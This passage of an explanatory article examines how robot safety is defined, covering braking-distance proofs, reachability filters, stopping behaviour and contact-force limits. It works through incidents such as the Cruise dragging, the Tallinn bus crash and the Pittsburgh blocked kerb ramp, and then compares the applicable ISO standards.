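vε + v²/(2b) < w

where v is the speed at which the robot approaches and w is the width of the zone. If the medicine robot has to stop within a half-metre zone in front of the pharmacy hatch, it must approach at less than 0.96 m/s.

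Another theorem covers an intersection where a second vehicle crosses the robot's path. The robot can get across if the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed and so never blocks the way.

Both results show only that some way to the goal exists, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions with deadlines. In the deadline version for the marked point, the robot can no longer choose freely when to brake, and every run the model allows ends in the zone on time. The deadline must allow time to react, accelerate, cover the distance and stop, which is about 24 seconds for a 20 m corridor, an approach speed of 0.9 m/s and an acceleration of 1 m/s².

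The safety theorems are much more useful to a hospital than the progress theorems. The safety theorems let visitors move however they like below a certain speed. The progress theorems require either an empty corridor or people who keep moving as they cross, and neither condition holds when two nurses stop to talk outside the pharmacy.

### Reachability analysis and barrier functions

The distance formula covers only braking. A robot that is too close to stop may still be able to steer around the obstacle. Reachability analysis accounts for this by computing all the states from which some safe continuation exists.

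Software can find inevitable collision states by working backwards from collisions. It marks every state in which the robot overlaps an obstacle, then every state from which the robot cannot avoid entering a marked state in the next instant, and repeats the second step until no new states appear. The result depends on the software's model of the robot and its surroundings.

The Hamilton–Jacobi version of this method, named after a type of equation from classical mechanics, gives each state x a value:

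W(x) = max over the robot's actions of (min over future time of the gap)

W(x) is the smallest gap the robot will ever have if it acts as well as it can. A negative gap means that the bodies overlap. For moving obstacles, a cautious designer also takes the minimum over everything the obstacles might do. If W is positive, the robot has a safe way to continue, and if W is negative, a collision is inevitable. At 1.5 m/s, the medicine robot needs 0.75 m to brake. If it is 0.5 m from the end wall and can't turn, W is −0.25 m.

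The drawback is the amount of computation. The standard method divides each variable into steps and calculates a value for every combination. With 100 steps per variable, a robot described by its position and heading has a million combinations, and adding its speed raises that to 100 million. Derajić explains that this takes too long to repeat each time the robot detects new surroundings.

Derajić's 2026 dissertation replaces most of this work with neural networks trained on precomputed reachability solutions. The smallest future gap can never be larger than the present one, so W equals the present gap minus a correction that is never negative. The robot calculates the present gap from its sensor data, and the network supplies only the correction, which should be 0.75 m in the wall example.

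Even a badly trained network therefore can't classify a position inside a detected obstacle as safe. But it can underestimate the correction, and then it will classify a state as safe when a collision can no longer be avoided. So the design guarantees only the simple rule that the gap must stay above zero. Whether the robot properly accounts for its momentum depends on how well the network was trained.

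Two of Derajić's methods use the learned values in a planner that repeatedly plans the next short stretch of movement. Such a planner can produce a plan in which the robot hits nothing but ends half a metre from a wall at full speed. Requiring W to be positive at the end of each plan prevents this, to the extent that the network is accurate.

Two other methods use the values in a safety filter, which checks each command and changes it as little as possible to keep a constraint satisfied. These filters rely on a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter enforces

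dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to approach more slowly the closer it gets.

For a robot that is driving straight at a wall, a suitable choice is h = d − s²/(2b), the room that would be left after braking. The condition then limits the robot's acceleration to at most b(αh/s − 1). With α = 1 per second, the medicine robot at 1.5 m/s would face these limits:

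- At 3 m from the wall, the filter allows an acceleration of up to 0.75 m/s², so it doesn't interfere with a robot that is cruising.
- At 1.5 m, the robot has to brake at 0.75 m/s², half its maximum.
- At 0.75 m, it has to brake as hard as it can.

Finding a good h is difficult for a robot that can also turn, particularly among several moving people. Derajić's filters use learned reachability values as h. In the version for moving obstacles, the network learns values for the robot and one obstacle, and the filter combines the values for each obstacle nearby.

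Derajić tested the methods in simulation and on real ground robots and drones. The methods avoided collisions better than hand-designed alternatives and methods that only check distances. The advantage was greatest when obstacles moved or the planner looked only a short way ahead. That makes sense, because a planner that looks far enough ahead will detect the wall without help. But these are experimental results for the scenarios Derajić tried, not a proof like the one for the distance formula.

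A fifth method reduces the computation needed for the preparation. For many robots, the best action at any moment is an extreme one, such as braking fully or steering fully left. Derajić's software searches through sequences of these extreme actions and learns from the results. It handled systems with up to 13 variables. A grid for 13 variables, with 100 steps for each, would need 10²⁶ combinations.

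### What the guarantee depends on

Passive safety depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula, including the top speed of everyone nearby. If a visitor runs at 3 m/s, the medicine robot needs 4.65 m of room at full speed. If it has kept only the 2.97 m needed for a walking visitor, it will still be moving at about 0.75 m/s when they collide.

A designer could set V to 3 m/s, but then the robot would have to slow to 0.18 m/s whenever someone was 1 m away. Mitsch and colleagues note that a designer could also choose a limit that covers most people, but the guarantee would then hold only with some probability.

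The braking figure can also be wrong, when the floor is wet or the load is heavier than usual. To catch such errors, Mitsch and colleagues derive a monitor from their proofs. It checks whether each new measurement fits the model and triggers a fail-safe action, such as a stop, if it doesn't. The monitor is useful, but it can detect a running visitor only after the visitor has started running, and it cannot restore room that the robot has already used up.

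A child hidden behind a linen trolley is a harder case. Even if the brakes are perfect and the child is slow, the software has not detected the child, so it has no position to put into the formula. If the child steps out 1 m ahead of the robot and freezes, the robot covers 30 cm before it reacts and needs another 75 cm to stop, so it hits the child at about 0.39 m/s.

The theorem for passive safety doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the robot can check its distance to everyone. The theorem for passive orientation safety does apply, but only because, under its definition of safety, a collision like this is the child's fault. The child was invisible when the robot chose its path, and the robot stayed within the area it could see. The model doesn't distinguish between a driver who came up from behind and a four-year-old who was behind a trolley. This division of responsibility is reasonable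 for two cars but poor for a robot and a small child, who can't be expected to know what the robot can see.

A stricter designer could assume that someone is about to step out of every hidden spot at speed V. The formula stays the same, but the robot becomes very slow. To pass an open door 60 cm away, the medicine robot would have to slow to about 0.21 m/s, and hospital corridors have many doors. The designer therefore has to decide how much delay to accept in order to protect people who are usually not there.

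### The bus in Tallinn

People can be hurt even when the other party has time to brake. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company, Tallinn Transport, put the number of injured at up to nine, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus also hit the robot, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

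Tallinn Transport says that the robot then left the scene, which may be an offence for a party to a traffic accident. The operator, Starship Technologies, disagrees and says its data show that the robot stayed at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Andrei Novikov, a Tallinn Transport board member, said that it was up to the police to establish what had happened.

Starship says the robot ran the red light because it misread the signal, which it attributes to the evening light, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Its chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, also said that a light sensor had not worked properly, according to 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), which retells a report from the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. The same article says the robot stayed for about ten minutes before support staff had it moved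 off the road. Starship has since routed its robots around the junction while it investigates.

If Starship is right, a better signal detector would have prevented the accident. But a robot that follows the passive friendly rule has a second safeguard, because the rule doesn't depend on traffic lights. If the robot had misread the signal but detected the bus, it would still have had to check whether the bus had room to stop. The bus apparently didn't, since the driver braked hard and still hit the robot.

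Suppose the robot had set off a little earlier and the bus had stopped a metre short of it. Nothing would have touched the robot, and the bus would have had enough room to brake, so the robot would have met the passive friendly condition. The passengers would still have fallen, but none of the definitions in this section counts their injuries, because each definition concerns contact between the robot and something else.

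The formula can partly allow for this. The braking figure b′ describes how hard the other party is able to brake, and a designer can replace it with how hard that party can brake without hurting anyone. Suppose a bus is travelling at 10 m/s and its driver reacts within a second. With emergency braking of 6 m/s², the bus needs about 18 m to stop. With braking of 1.2 m/s², gentle enough for most standing passengers to keep their balance, it needs about 52 m. The robot would also have to detect the bus from that far away, and on a busy street it might wait a long time for a gap.

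## Stopping as the safe state

A robot that follows the passive safety rule brakes whenever it finds no safe movement, and the rule requires nothing more once the robot is at rest. This relies on the premise that a machine at rest harms no one, which engineers inherited from factory machinery. The premise suits a lathe bolted to the floor, because a stopped lathe can no longer catch a sleeve and is still in its intended place. But a mobile robot may stop anywhere along its route, including places where it is in the way.

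### Kinds of stop

A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button to end a danger, and the machine stays off until someone resets it by hand. A protective stop is usually triggered by a sensor. If a visitor steps into the zone that the medicine robot's scanner monitors, the robot halts, and it may start moving again by itself when the zone is clear. The robot might make dozens of protective stops in a shift and go for months without an emergency stop.

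IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, also sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately and leaves the rest to brakes and friction.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then cuts it.
- A category 2 stop slows the machine in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards.

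An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 works even if the control software has crashed, but it can lock the wheels, and at 1.5 m/s the medicine robot may then skid or throw its load. Category 1 avoids that, provided the motors and their controller still work.

Driverless cars have a separate concept, the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. A car can reach this condition by stopping in its lane or by pulling over first. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but requires it to keep driving after detecting a reason to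 stop.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Their findings against the car are therefore fairly credible.

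| Time from impact | What happened |
|---:|---|
| −7.9 s | A woman steps onto the crossing against the signal. The car is doing 9 km/h and speeding up. |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the car's lane. The car is doing 22 km/h. |
| −4.7 s | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the next lane. |
| −2.9 s | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −0.8 s | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it. |
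| −0.25 s | The car's software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good. |

The car had been tracking the woman for half a minute before she stepped onto the crossing. It accelerated while she was in its lane because its software predicted that she would have left it by the time the car arrived. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan crossed, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the car lost track of her and then recognised her only intermittently. It eventually braked for an unidentified object in the road. According to Exponent, the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

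Three errors led the car to drive on, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's location wrong. It classified the collision as a side impact, and after the car had stood still for about a twentieth of a second, it began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition.

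The car dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never recognised that someone was underneath. Her body resisted the movement, one front wheel spun, and the software responded to the wheel slip by stopping the car. Without the slip, the car might have gone on for 30 m. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

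Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the car did what its design required. Its perception was wrong, but the specification was also at fault because it let the car move after hitting something it had not identified. A designer could have fixed the specification without better sensors. Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff.

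Even after the car finally stopped, it was not harmless, because a tyre was resting on at least one of the woman's legs. The emergency crew nevertheless asked Cruise's staff not to move the car until they could free her, since moving it might have made her injuries worse. She survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the regulator, the company had failed to disclose the dragging when they met the morning after the crash.

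### A blocked kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

A robot can also endanger people without touching them or moving. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a powered wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had left her stuck in a busy street. The lights were about to change, and the robot, made by Starship Technologies, was standing on the kerb ramp she needed, apparently waiting to cross the other way. She had to force her chair over the kerb beside the ramp to get out of the road. The university paused the trial.

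This robot met even the passive friendly rule, since it was at rest and Ackerman had enough room to brake. But that room was in a traffic lane, and under the rule a road is as good a place to stop as a pavement.

A robot 55 cm wide stopped on a ramp 1.2 m wide leaves at most 65 cm, roughly the width of a powered wheelchair with no clearance. A pedestrian could have stepped up anywhere along the kerb and might not have noticed the robot, so whether a stop is harmless depends on who needs to get past.

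Robots on small wheels tend to need the same narrow places as wheelchair users, such as ramps, lifts and automatic doors. The obvious place for the medicine robot to wait for a lift is right in front of the doors, where it would block a patient coming out in a wheelchair. Moving its waiting point on the map two metres to the side would keep the doorway clear.

### When many robots stop together

One stopped driverless taxi is a nuisance to the drivers behind it, but a whole fleet can stop at once because the cars share software, a mobile network and a team of remote staff. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked the streets. Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network during a music festival.

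By August 2023, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had counted 55 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with firefighters' work. In the most serious dispute, later that month, the fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance taking a badly injured pedestrian to hospital. The pedestrian died. Cruise replied that one of the cars had left promptly and that traffic, including another ambulance, had been able to pass the other. Whichever account is right, a car cannot identify its own stop as dangerous if it cannot detect that an ambulance crew needs the lane.

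Koopman suggests that criticism of such strandings may have influenced the design that made the Cruise car pull over so quickly in October. This is conjecture, but a designer who gets complaints about cars blocking the road does have a reason to make the cars clear the lane sooner, which leaves less time to find out whether anyone is underneath.

The largest stall happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

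Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its decision before it proceeds. With so many signals dark at once, the requests piled up and the cars waited for answers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car requests help once every four hours of driving, and the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. The fleet then sends about three requests a minute, and no car waits long. If a power cut makes each car request help every 20 minutes, 800 moving cars would send 40 requests a minute. Cars stop while they wait, so the number of moving cars falls until the staff can keep up, which happens when 200 cars are moving and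 the other 600 are stopped in the road.

This makes Koopman's proposal harder to apply across a fleet. Waiting for a person makes sense after a single collision, but after an earthquake the staff would be busiest when stopped cars were most in the way of ambulances. The company needs either enough staff for the busiest hour of the year or cars that can at least clear a lane without help. A hospital faces a smaller version of this problem if its wireless network fails and all its robots stop in the corridors as staff start moving patients.

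### Robots that fall when the power goes off

For a four-wheeled cart, being at rest is nearly the same as being without power, because its centre of mass lies above the area between its wheels and it stays upright even with the motors off. A humanoid needs its motors to stand still. They hold its knees and hips against gravity and keep correcting its balance, and if it loses power, its joints give way.

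Stiff legs alone would not solve the problem. A body that pivots freely at the ankles behaves like an upside-down pendulum, for which a small lean θ grows according to

d²θ/dt² = (g/L) · θ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the height of the centre of mass above the ankles. The robot tips faster the further it leans. If L is 0.9 m, a lean of 1° becomes 10° in about 0.9 seconds.

A humanoid that is standing still can release a lot of energy if it falls. Digit 5, made by the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass is at half its height, a fall to the floor releases about 1,150 joules, roughly the kinetic energy of the fully loaded pallet carrier at full speed. A rule about speed would classify the robot as safe while it stands still.

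Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that earlier versions of the company's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if communication with that controller failed, which created a new risk of injury.

The company then put a safety controller inside the robot and gave it a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to rest under control before cutting the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller meets performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The grade measures how reliably the safety function operates, not whether stopping was the right response. A robot can also lose its balance with the power on. IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics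 and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots* reported that a Digit collapsed while stacking boxes at a trade show in 2023. Agility kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

Standards for factory robots are mostly written for machines that stay upright when they stop. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms. Agility, which sells robots, proposed the standard and is helping to write it. The company has a commercial interest in the requirements, but it also has more experience than most of how such robots fail.

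The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover homes and other non-industrial settings, road vehicles, floor-cleaning robots, machines that people ride or wear, or robots that an operator steers continuously. It also does not cover hazards from special hygiene requirements or dangerous loads such as acids. A humanoid carrying medicine through a public hospital corridor would therefore not be covered. ISO points to other standards for such places, including ISO 13482 for service robots.

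In June 2026 the document was at stage 30.20, where ISO has begun consulting the responsible committee on a draft. A wider vote by national standards bodies normally follows, then approval and publication, so the requirements could still change. A second part will cover how a factory integrates these robots into its work, which matters because the factory's layout determines where a robot can fall without hitting anyone.

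### Step aside, stand still or sit down

Agility Robotics presented Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The company uses "cooperatively safe" to mean that the robot can share a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers. The term does not mean that contact with the robot would be harmless, which would require limits on force.

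The robot uses cameras and other sensors to look for people, and it can respond by getting out of the way, stopping, or lowering itself into a seated position. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* that the robot may move aside for someone walking towards it and stand still while someone passes. In the company's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Tangermann quotes Agility's technology chief as saying that the choice depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. 凤凰网 adds that a separate safety controller triggers graded responses when someone enters the danger zone.

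Sitting down makes sense when a person suddenly appears close to the robot. Halving the height of the robot's centre of mass halves the energy a fall would release, and its upper body can no longer land on someone nearly two metres away. The seated posture is also easier to hold if the power fails. But sitting down takes time and requires the robot to move while next to a person. Once seated, it can't step aside quickly, and a 129 kg machine in the middle of an aisle may block a forklift or a fire exit.

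Digit's earlier models had logged more than 65,000 hours by September, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Those hours provide little evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people, because the earlier robots had to work behind barriers. The article also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger safety risk near people. Agility plans to give the first customers early access in the first half of 2027, so there is no evidence from ordinary workplaces yet.

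### The case for stopping, and what it leaves out

Stopping is still the best default for a robot with little information about its situation. If the robot has lost its position or its camera has failed, it has no good basis for choosing where to drive, and braking takes less information than any other manoeuvre. Stopping also removes the robot's kinetic energy and gives a human time to look at the problem. Most people can walk around a stationary machine more easily than they can guess where a moving one will go. The Cruise collision supports stopping as the default, since the woman would not have been dragged if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

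The argument for stopping is strongest for the first few seconds. After that, the robot or its operator can usually find out more, and the stop may become more harmful. Suppose the medicine robot halts in front of the resuscitation room, and an emergency team needs that door four times a day at random moments. The chance that a team arrives while the robot is there is about 0.05% if it stays for ten seconds, nearly 3% for ten minutes, and about 15% for an hour. Driving on with a faulty scanner could easily be riskier than stopping for ten seconds, but it might be safer than blocking the door for an hour, and having a porter push the robot away might be safer still.

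A better rule has to account for where the robot stops, for how long, and who the stop is safe for. Location is the easiest part. The hospital can mark doors, ramps and lift entrances on the robot's map as places to avoid, and mark bays where it can wait. Before entering a narrow stretch, the robot also needs to check that it can get out at the other end. These measures help only while the robot knows its position, and they won't prevent an emergency stop in a doorway.

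A robot needs a timer for how long it has been stopped, and someone to respond to it. After ten seconds in a doorway the robot might look for a clear bay nearby, and after a minute it might call a porter. It should also have a brake release that a nurse can find without training, because a 40 kg cart is easy to push aside when its wheels turn freely. On a slope the robot could roll away when the brake is released, so the designer has to decide whether the release should work on slopes. A humanoid can stay upright only as long as its battery lasts, so it needs to sit down before the battery runs out.

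Knowing who a stop is safe for is much harder. The robot would have to recognise that a wheelchair user can't step over a kerb, or that the people running towards it need the door behind it. It would also need to account for people it can't yet detect, such as a patient about to come out of the lift. A designer can handle some of these cases by leaving enough room for a wheelchair or a bed at every planned waiting place. For the rest, the robot has to recognise what the people around it are trying to do.

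## Safety as contact that does not injure

The definitions so far count any touch by a moving robot as a failure. That is too strict for a factory where a robot arm hands parts to a worker, because the worker's hand will eventually touch the arm. Industrial standards therefore allow the robot to touch people, provided the contact stays below limits for pain and injury.

### Keeping away or hitting gently

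Factories have two main ways to let a moving robot share a space with people without a fence. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops in time to be at rest before the two meet. As under passive safety, the distance it needs grows with its speed. Under power and force limiting, the robot may come within any distance of a person, but the designer restricts its speed, motor force, weight and shape so that a collision does no harm. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) says that safety measures must either avoid collisions or keep their force and pressure below set limits.

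Force limiting protects even people whom the sensors miss. Separation monitoring can't help a child hidden behind a linen trolley, but a robot that always moves gently enough would only nudge the child. The drawback is that the robot must always be slow, light or soft. A designer can combine the two methods, so that the robot drives fast in an empty corridor and slows to a harmless speed when it detects someone. However, this gives up much of the protection for people it hasn't detected.

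### Where the limits came from

Most of the numbers come from DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Its *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives pressure limits for 29 points on the body and force limits for 12 regions. The same values appear in ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO kept them unchanged in its 2025 standard for industrial robots.

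The pressure limits come from a pain study at the University of Mainz. Researchers slowly pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which it became painful. The limit for each point on the body is the third quartile of these pressures, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it.

For the force limits, DGUV's researchers instead reviewed 180 publications and chose values meant to stay below level 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the level for minor injuries. People tolerate a short knock better than a sustained squeeze, so the specification doubles both the force and pressure limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull and face.

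A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. For sustained contact with the shin, these are 130 N and 220 N/cm². A metal corner that touches the shin over half a square centimetre reaches the pressure limit at 110 N, before it reaches the force limit. A broad padded surface keeps the pressure low, and the force limit then protects the deeper tissue.

The limits are more precise than the evidence for them justifies. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues call most of them preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. A later report from DGUV states that the limits come from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on human subjects. That criticism applies more to the force limits than to the Mainz pressure values. The report describes newer experiments in which researchers struck more than 100 people with a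 pendulum and pinched them with a measuring device. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF used the results to calculate replacement limits for all 29 points, but the 2025 standard still contains the old ones.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A designer needs to know how fast the robot may go, so ISO/TS 15066 converts force into speed with a simple collision model. Zanella and colleagues derive it step by step:

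- A robot of mass m_R meets a body part of effective mass m_H at relative speed v. The flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k.
- The spring is most compressed at the moment when both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H).
- By then the two bodies have lost ½μv² of kinetic energy, where μ = m_H·m_R/(m_H + m_R) is the reduced mass.
- The spring has stored this energy, which equals F²/(2k) when the force is F.

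Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted relative speed:

v = F/√(μk)

The effective mass is how much of the body's mass has to move when something hits it. For the chest it is 40 kg, according to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). For the lower leg it is the mass of the whole body, 75 kg, because people can't pull back a leg they are standing on.

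### The medicine robot's permitted speed

For the chest, F is 140 N and k is 25 N/mm. The medicine robot also weighs 40 kg, so μ is 20 kg and the formula permits 0.20 m/s. For the lower leg, F is 130 N, k is 60 N/mm and μ is 26 kg, which gives 0.10 m/s. The doubled limits for a brief knock double these speeds:

| Brief contact | Force limit | Permitted speed | Force at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
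| Chest | 280 N | 0.40 m/s | 1,060 N |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 0.21 m/s | 1,880 N |
| Lower leg, trapped against a wall | 260 N | 0.17 m/s | 2,320 N |

At full speed, the robot would hit a shin with about seven times the permitted force. Keeping to 0.21 m/s would lengthen its trip down a 60 m corridor from 40 seconds to nearly five minutes.

ISO wrote these limits for industrial arms, so they don't bind the medicine robot and serve only as a reference. ISO/TS 15066 estimates an arm's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its payload, which is reasonable for a jointed arm on a fixed base. But when a cart hits someone, its whole mass is moving forward. A designer who used the arm formula for the medicine robot would enter 20 kg and get a permitted speed of 0.27 m/s for the shin, which is too fast.

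The table's last row covers a case the specification's formula leaves out. If a patient stands with one leg against a bed frame, the leg can't move away. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite in such cases, so that μ equals the robot's full 40 kg. After the first peak, the robot's steady push also has to stay below 130 N. DGUV requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

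A heavier robot doesn't have to be much slower under this formula. The fully loaded pallet carrier, at about 1,600 kg, could touch a shin at 0.13 m/s, because μ depends almost entirely on the person's mass once the robot is much heavier than the person. But at that speed the carrier would have about 12 joules of kinetic energy, and the leg can absorb only about half a joule without exceeding the limit. Unless the carrier brakes, it will keep pushing against the leg with the remaining energy.

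Making the robot softer helps more than making it lighter. With a foam bumper that behaves like a spring of 5 N/mm, the medicine robot's permitted speed for contact with a shin would rise from 0.21 to 0.75 m/s, and the foam would compress by about 5 cm. To permit 1.5 m/s, the bumper would have to be even softer and compress by about 22 cm, which is a lot to add to the front of a cart that has to fit into lifts.

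The formula also limits relative speed, which the robot only partly controls. A visitor who walks into the parked robot at 1.1 m/s is moving at about five times the shin limit. The robot wouldn't be at fault under passive safety, but a limit on contact force applies no matter who caused the collision.

### Children and frail adults

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and many people in a hospital corridor are not. Memmesheimer and colleagues, whose safety assessors included occupational-safety experts, point out that industrial standards assume a healthy working adult who has been briefed on the risks. A factory can follow DGUV's advice to hire qualified operators and keep third persons out of the robot's area, but nearly everyone on a ward is a third person.

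Entering a child's weight into the formula makes the problem worse, because it allows the robot to go faster. If the robot bumps a 12 kg toddler in the chest, μ falls to 9 kg and the permitted speed rises from 0.40 to 0.58 m/s. The arithmetic is right, because a lighter body moves away more easily, so the flesh is compressed less. But the toddler would be moving at about 0.45 m/s by the time the force peaked, and would probably fall over. A proper calculation would also need a force limit and a stiffness for a toddler's chest, which the adult table doesn't provide.

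In the earlier example of a child who steps out from behind a linen trolley, the robot was still moving at 0.39 m/s on impact. This speed is just within the adult limit for the chest but nearly twice the limit for the shin. A small child's face may also be level with the front of the cart, and DGUV wants designers to rule out contact with the head.

A force that a factory worker would barely notice may injure a frail adult with brittle bones or thin skin. Pain is also a poor warning for some patients, because a person with nerve damage in the feet may feel nothing when the robot's edge breaks the skin.

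### Harm from falling

A gentle push can cause a serious injury if the person falls. DGUV's guidance says that a robot must not knock the operator over, but the limits in its table apply only to the spot where the robot touches the body.

A rough calculation shows that a robot moving within the chest limit could still make a patient fall. Someone whose centre of mass is 90 cm up and 5 cm in front of the heels has to step back if a push moves the body faster than about 0.17 m/s. If the robot runs into a 45 kg patient at 0.40 m/s, the maximum speed under the chest limit, the two would move on together at about 0.19 m/s. A healthy visitor would take a step, but a patient on crutches might not manage it. A 60 kg person's fall from standing releases about 500 joules, roughly 300 times the energy that the flesh may absorb under the chest limit.

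KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a lawsuit in Tempe, Arizona, that alleges an injury of this kind. Trudy Perez was 73 and working as a parking attendant at an Arizona State University garage in autumn 2023. She alleges that a Starship delivery robot crossed in front of her, then reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down, causing a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment. According to the university police report, the robot drove away moments after the fall and then reversed a second time. The officer recorded a cut on her arm but could not have seen a fracture that doctors diagnosed later, so the report neither confirms nor refutes that part of her claim.

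If the allegations are true, the force of the robot against her legs might be a very poor measure of how badly she was hurt. A specification for such a robot would also have to cover the fall, for example by requiring the robot to check behind itself before reversing, or to stay further from people who are unsteady on their feet.

### Which standard covers which robot

A hospital that wants to follow a standard needs one that covers both the machine and the place. ISO has three main candidates. ISO 10218 consists of *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, on the industrial robot itself, and *Part 2* (2025), on the finished installation. ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023), covers driverless trucks. ISO 13482 was first titled *Robots and robotic devices -- Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), and its second edition has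 the broader title *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*.

| Standard | Machines | Places | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and robot cells | Industrial workplaces closed to the public | Current edition 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots | Mainly industrial sites | Current edition 2023, due for revision |
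| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; in the new edition, service robots | Personal and commercial settings, excluding industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition; replacement in final approval in June 2026 |

It is unclear whether the new ISO 13482 had been published by December 2026. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026", but ISO's listing in June still showed a final draft.

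None of the three standards fully fits the medicine robot. ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots, places open to the public and the movement of robots on mobile platforms. ISO 3691-4 fits the machine better than it fits the corridor, because it was written for workplaces with trained staff. ISO 13482 is the closest match, since the 2014 edition already covers users of any age or capability. However, the new edition excludes medical applications, so the manufacturer would have to establish that carrying medicine isn't one. It probably isn't if the robot only transports a closed box.

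The standards fit other settings even less well. A draft of the new ISO 13482 contains no requirements for service robots in road traffic, although a pavement robot has to cross roads. The draft standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, doesn't cover public places. Memmesheimer and colleagues could name only two candidate standards for their cleaning robots, ISO 13482 and IEC 63327. The latter is for commercial floor-cleaning machines and at least mentions crowds. They also describe harms that no contact limit would prevent, such as a litter-collecting robot picking up someone's medical supplies or knocking over a charcoal grill.

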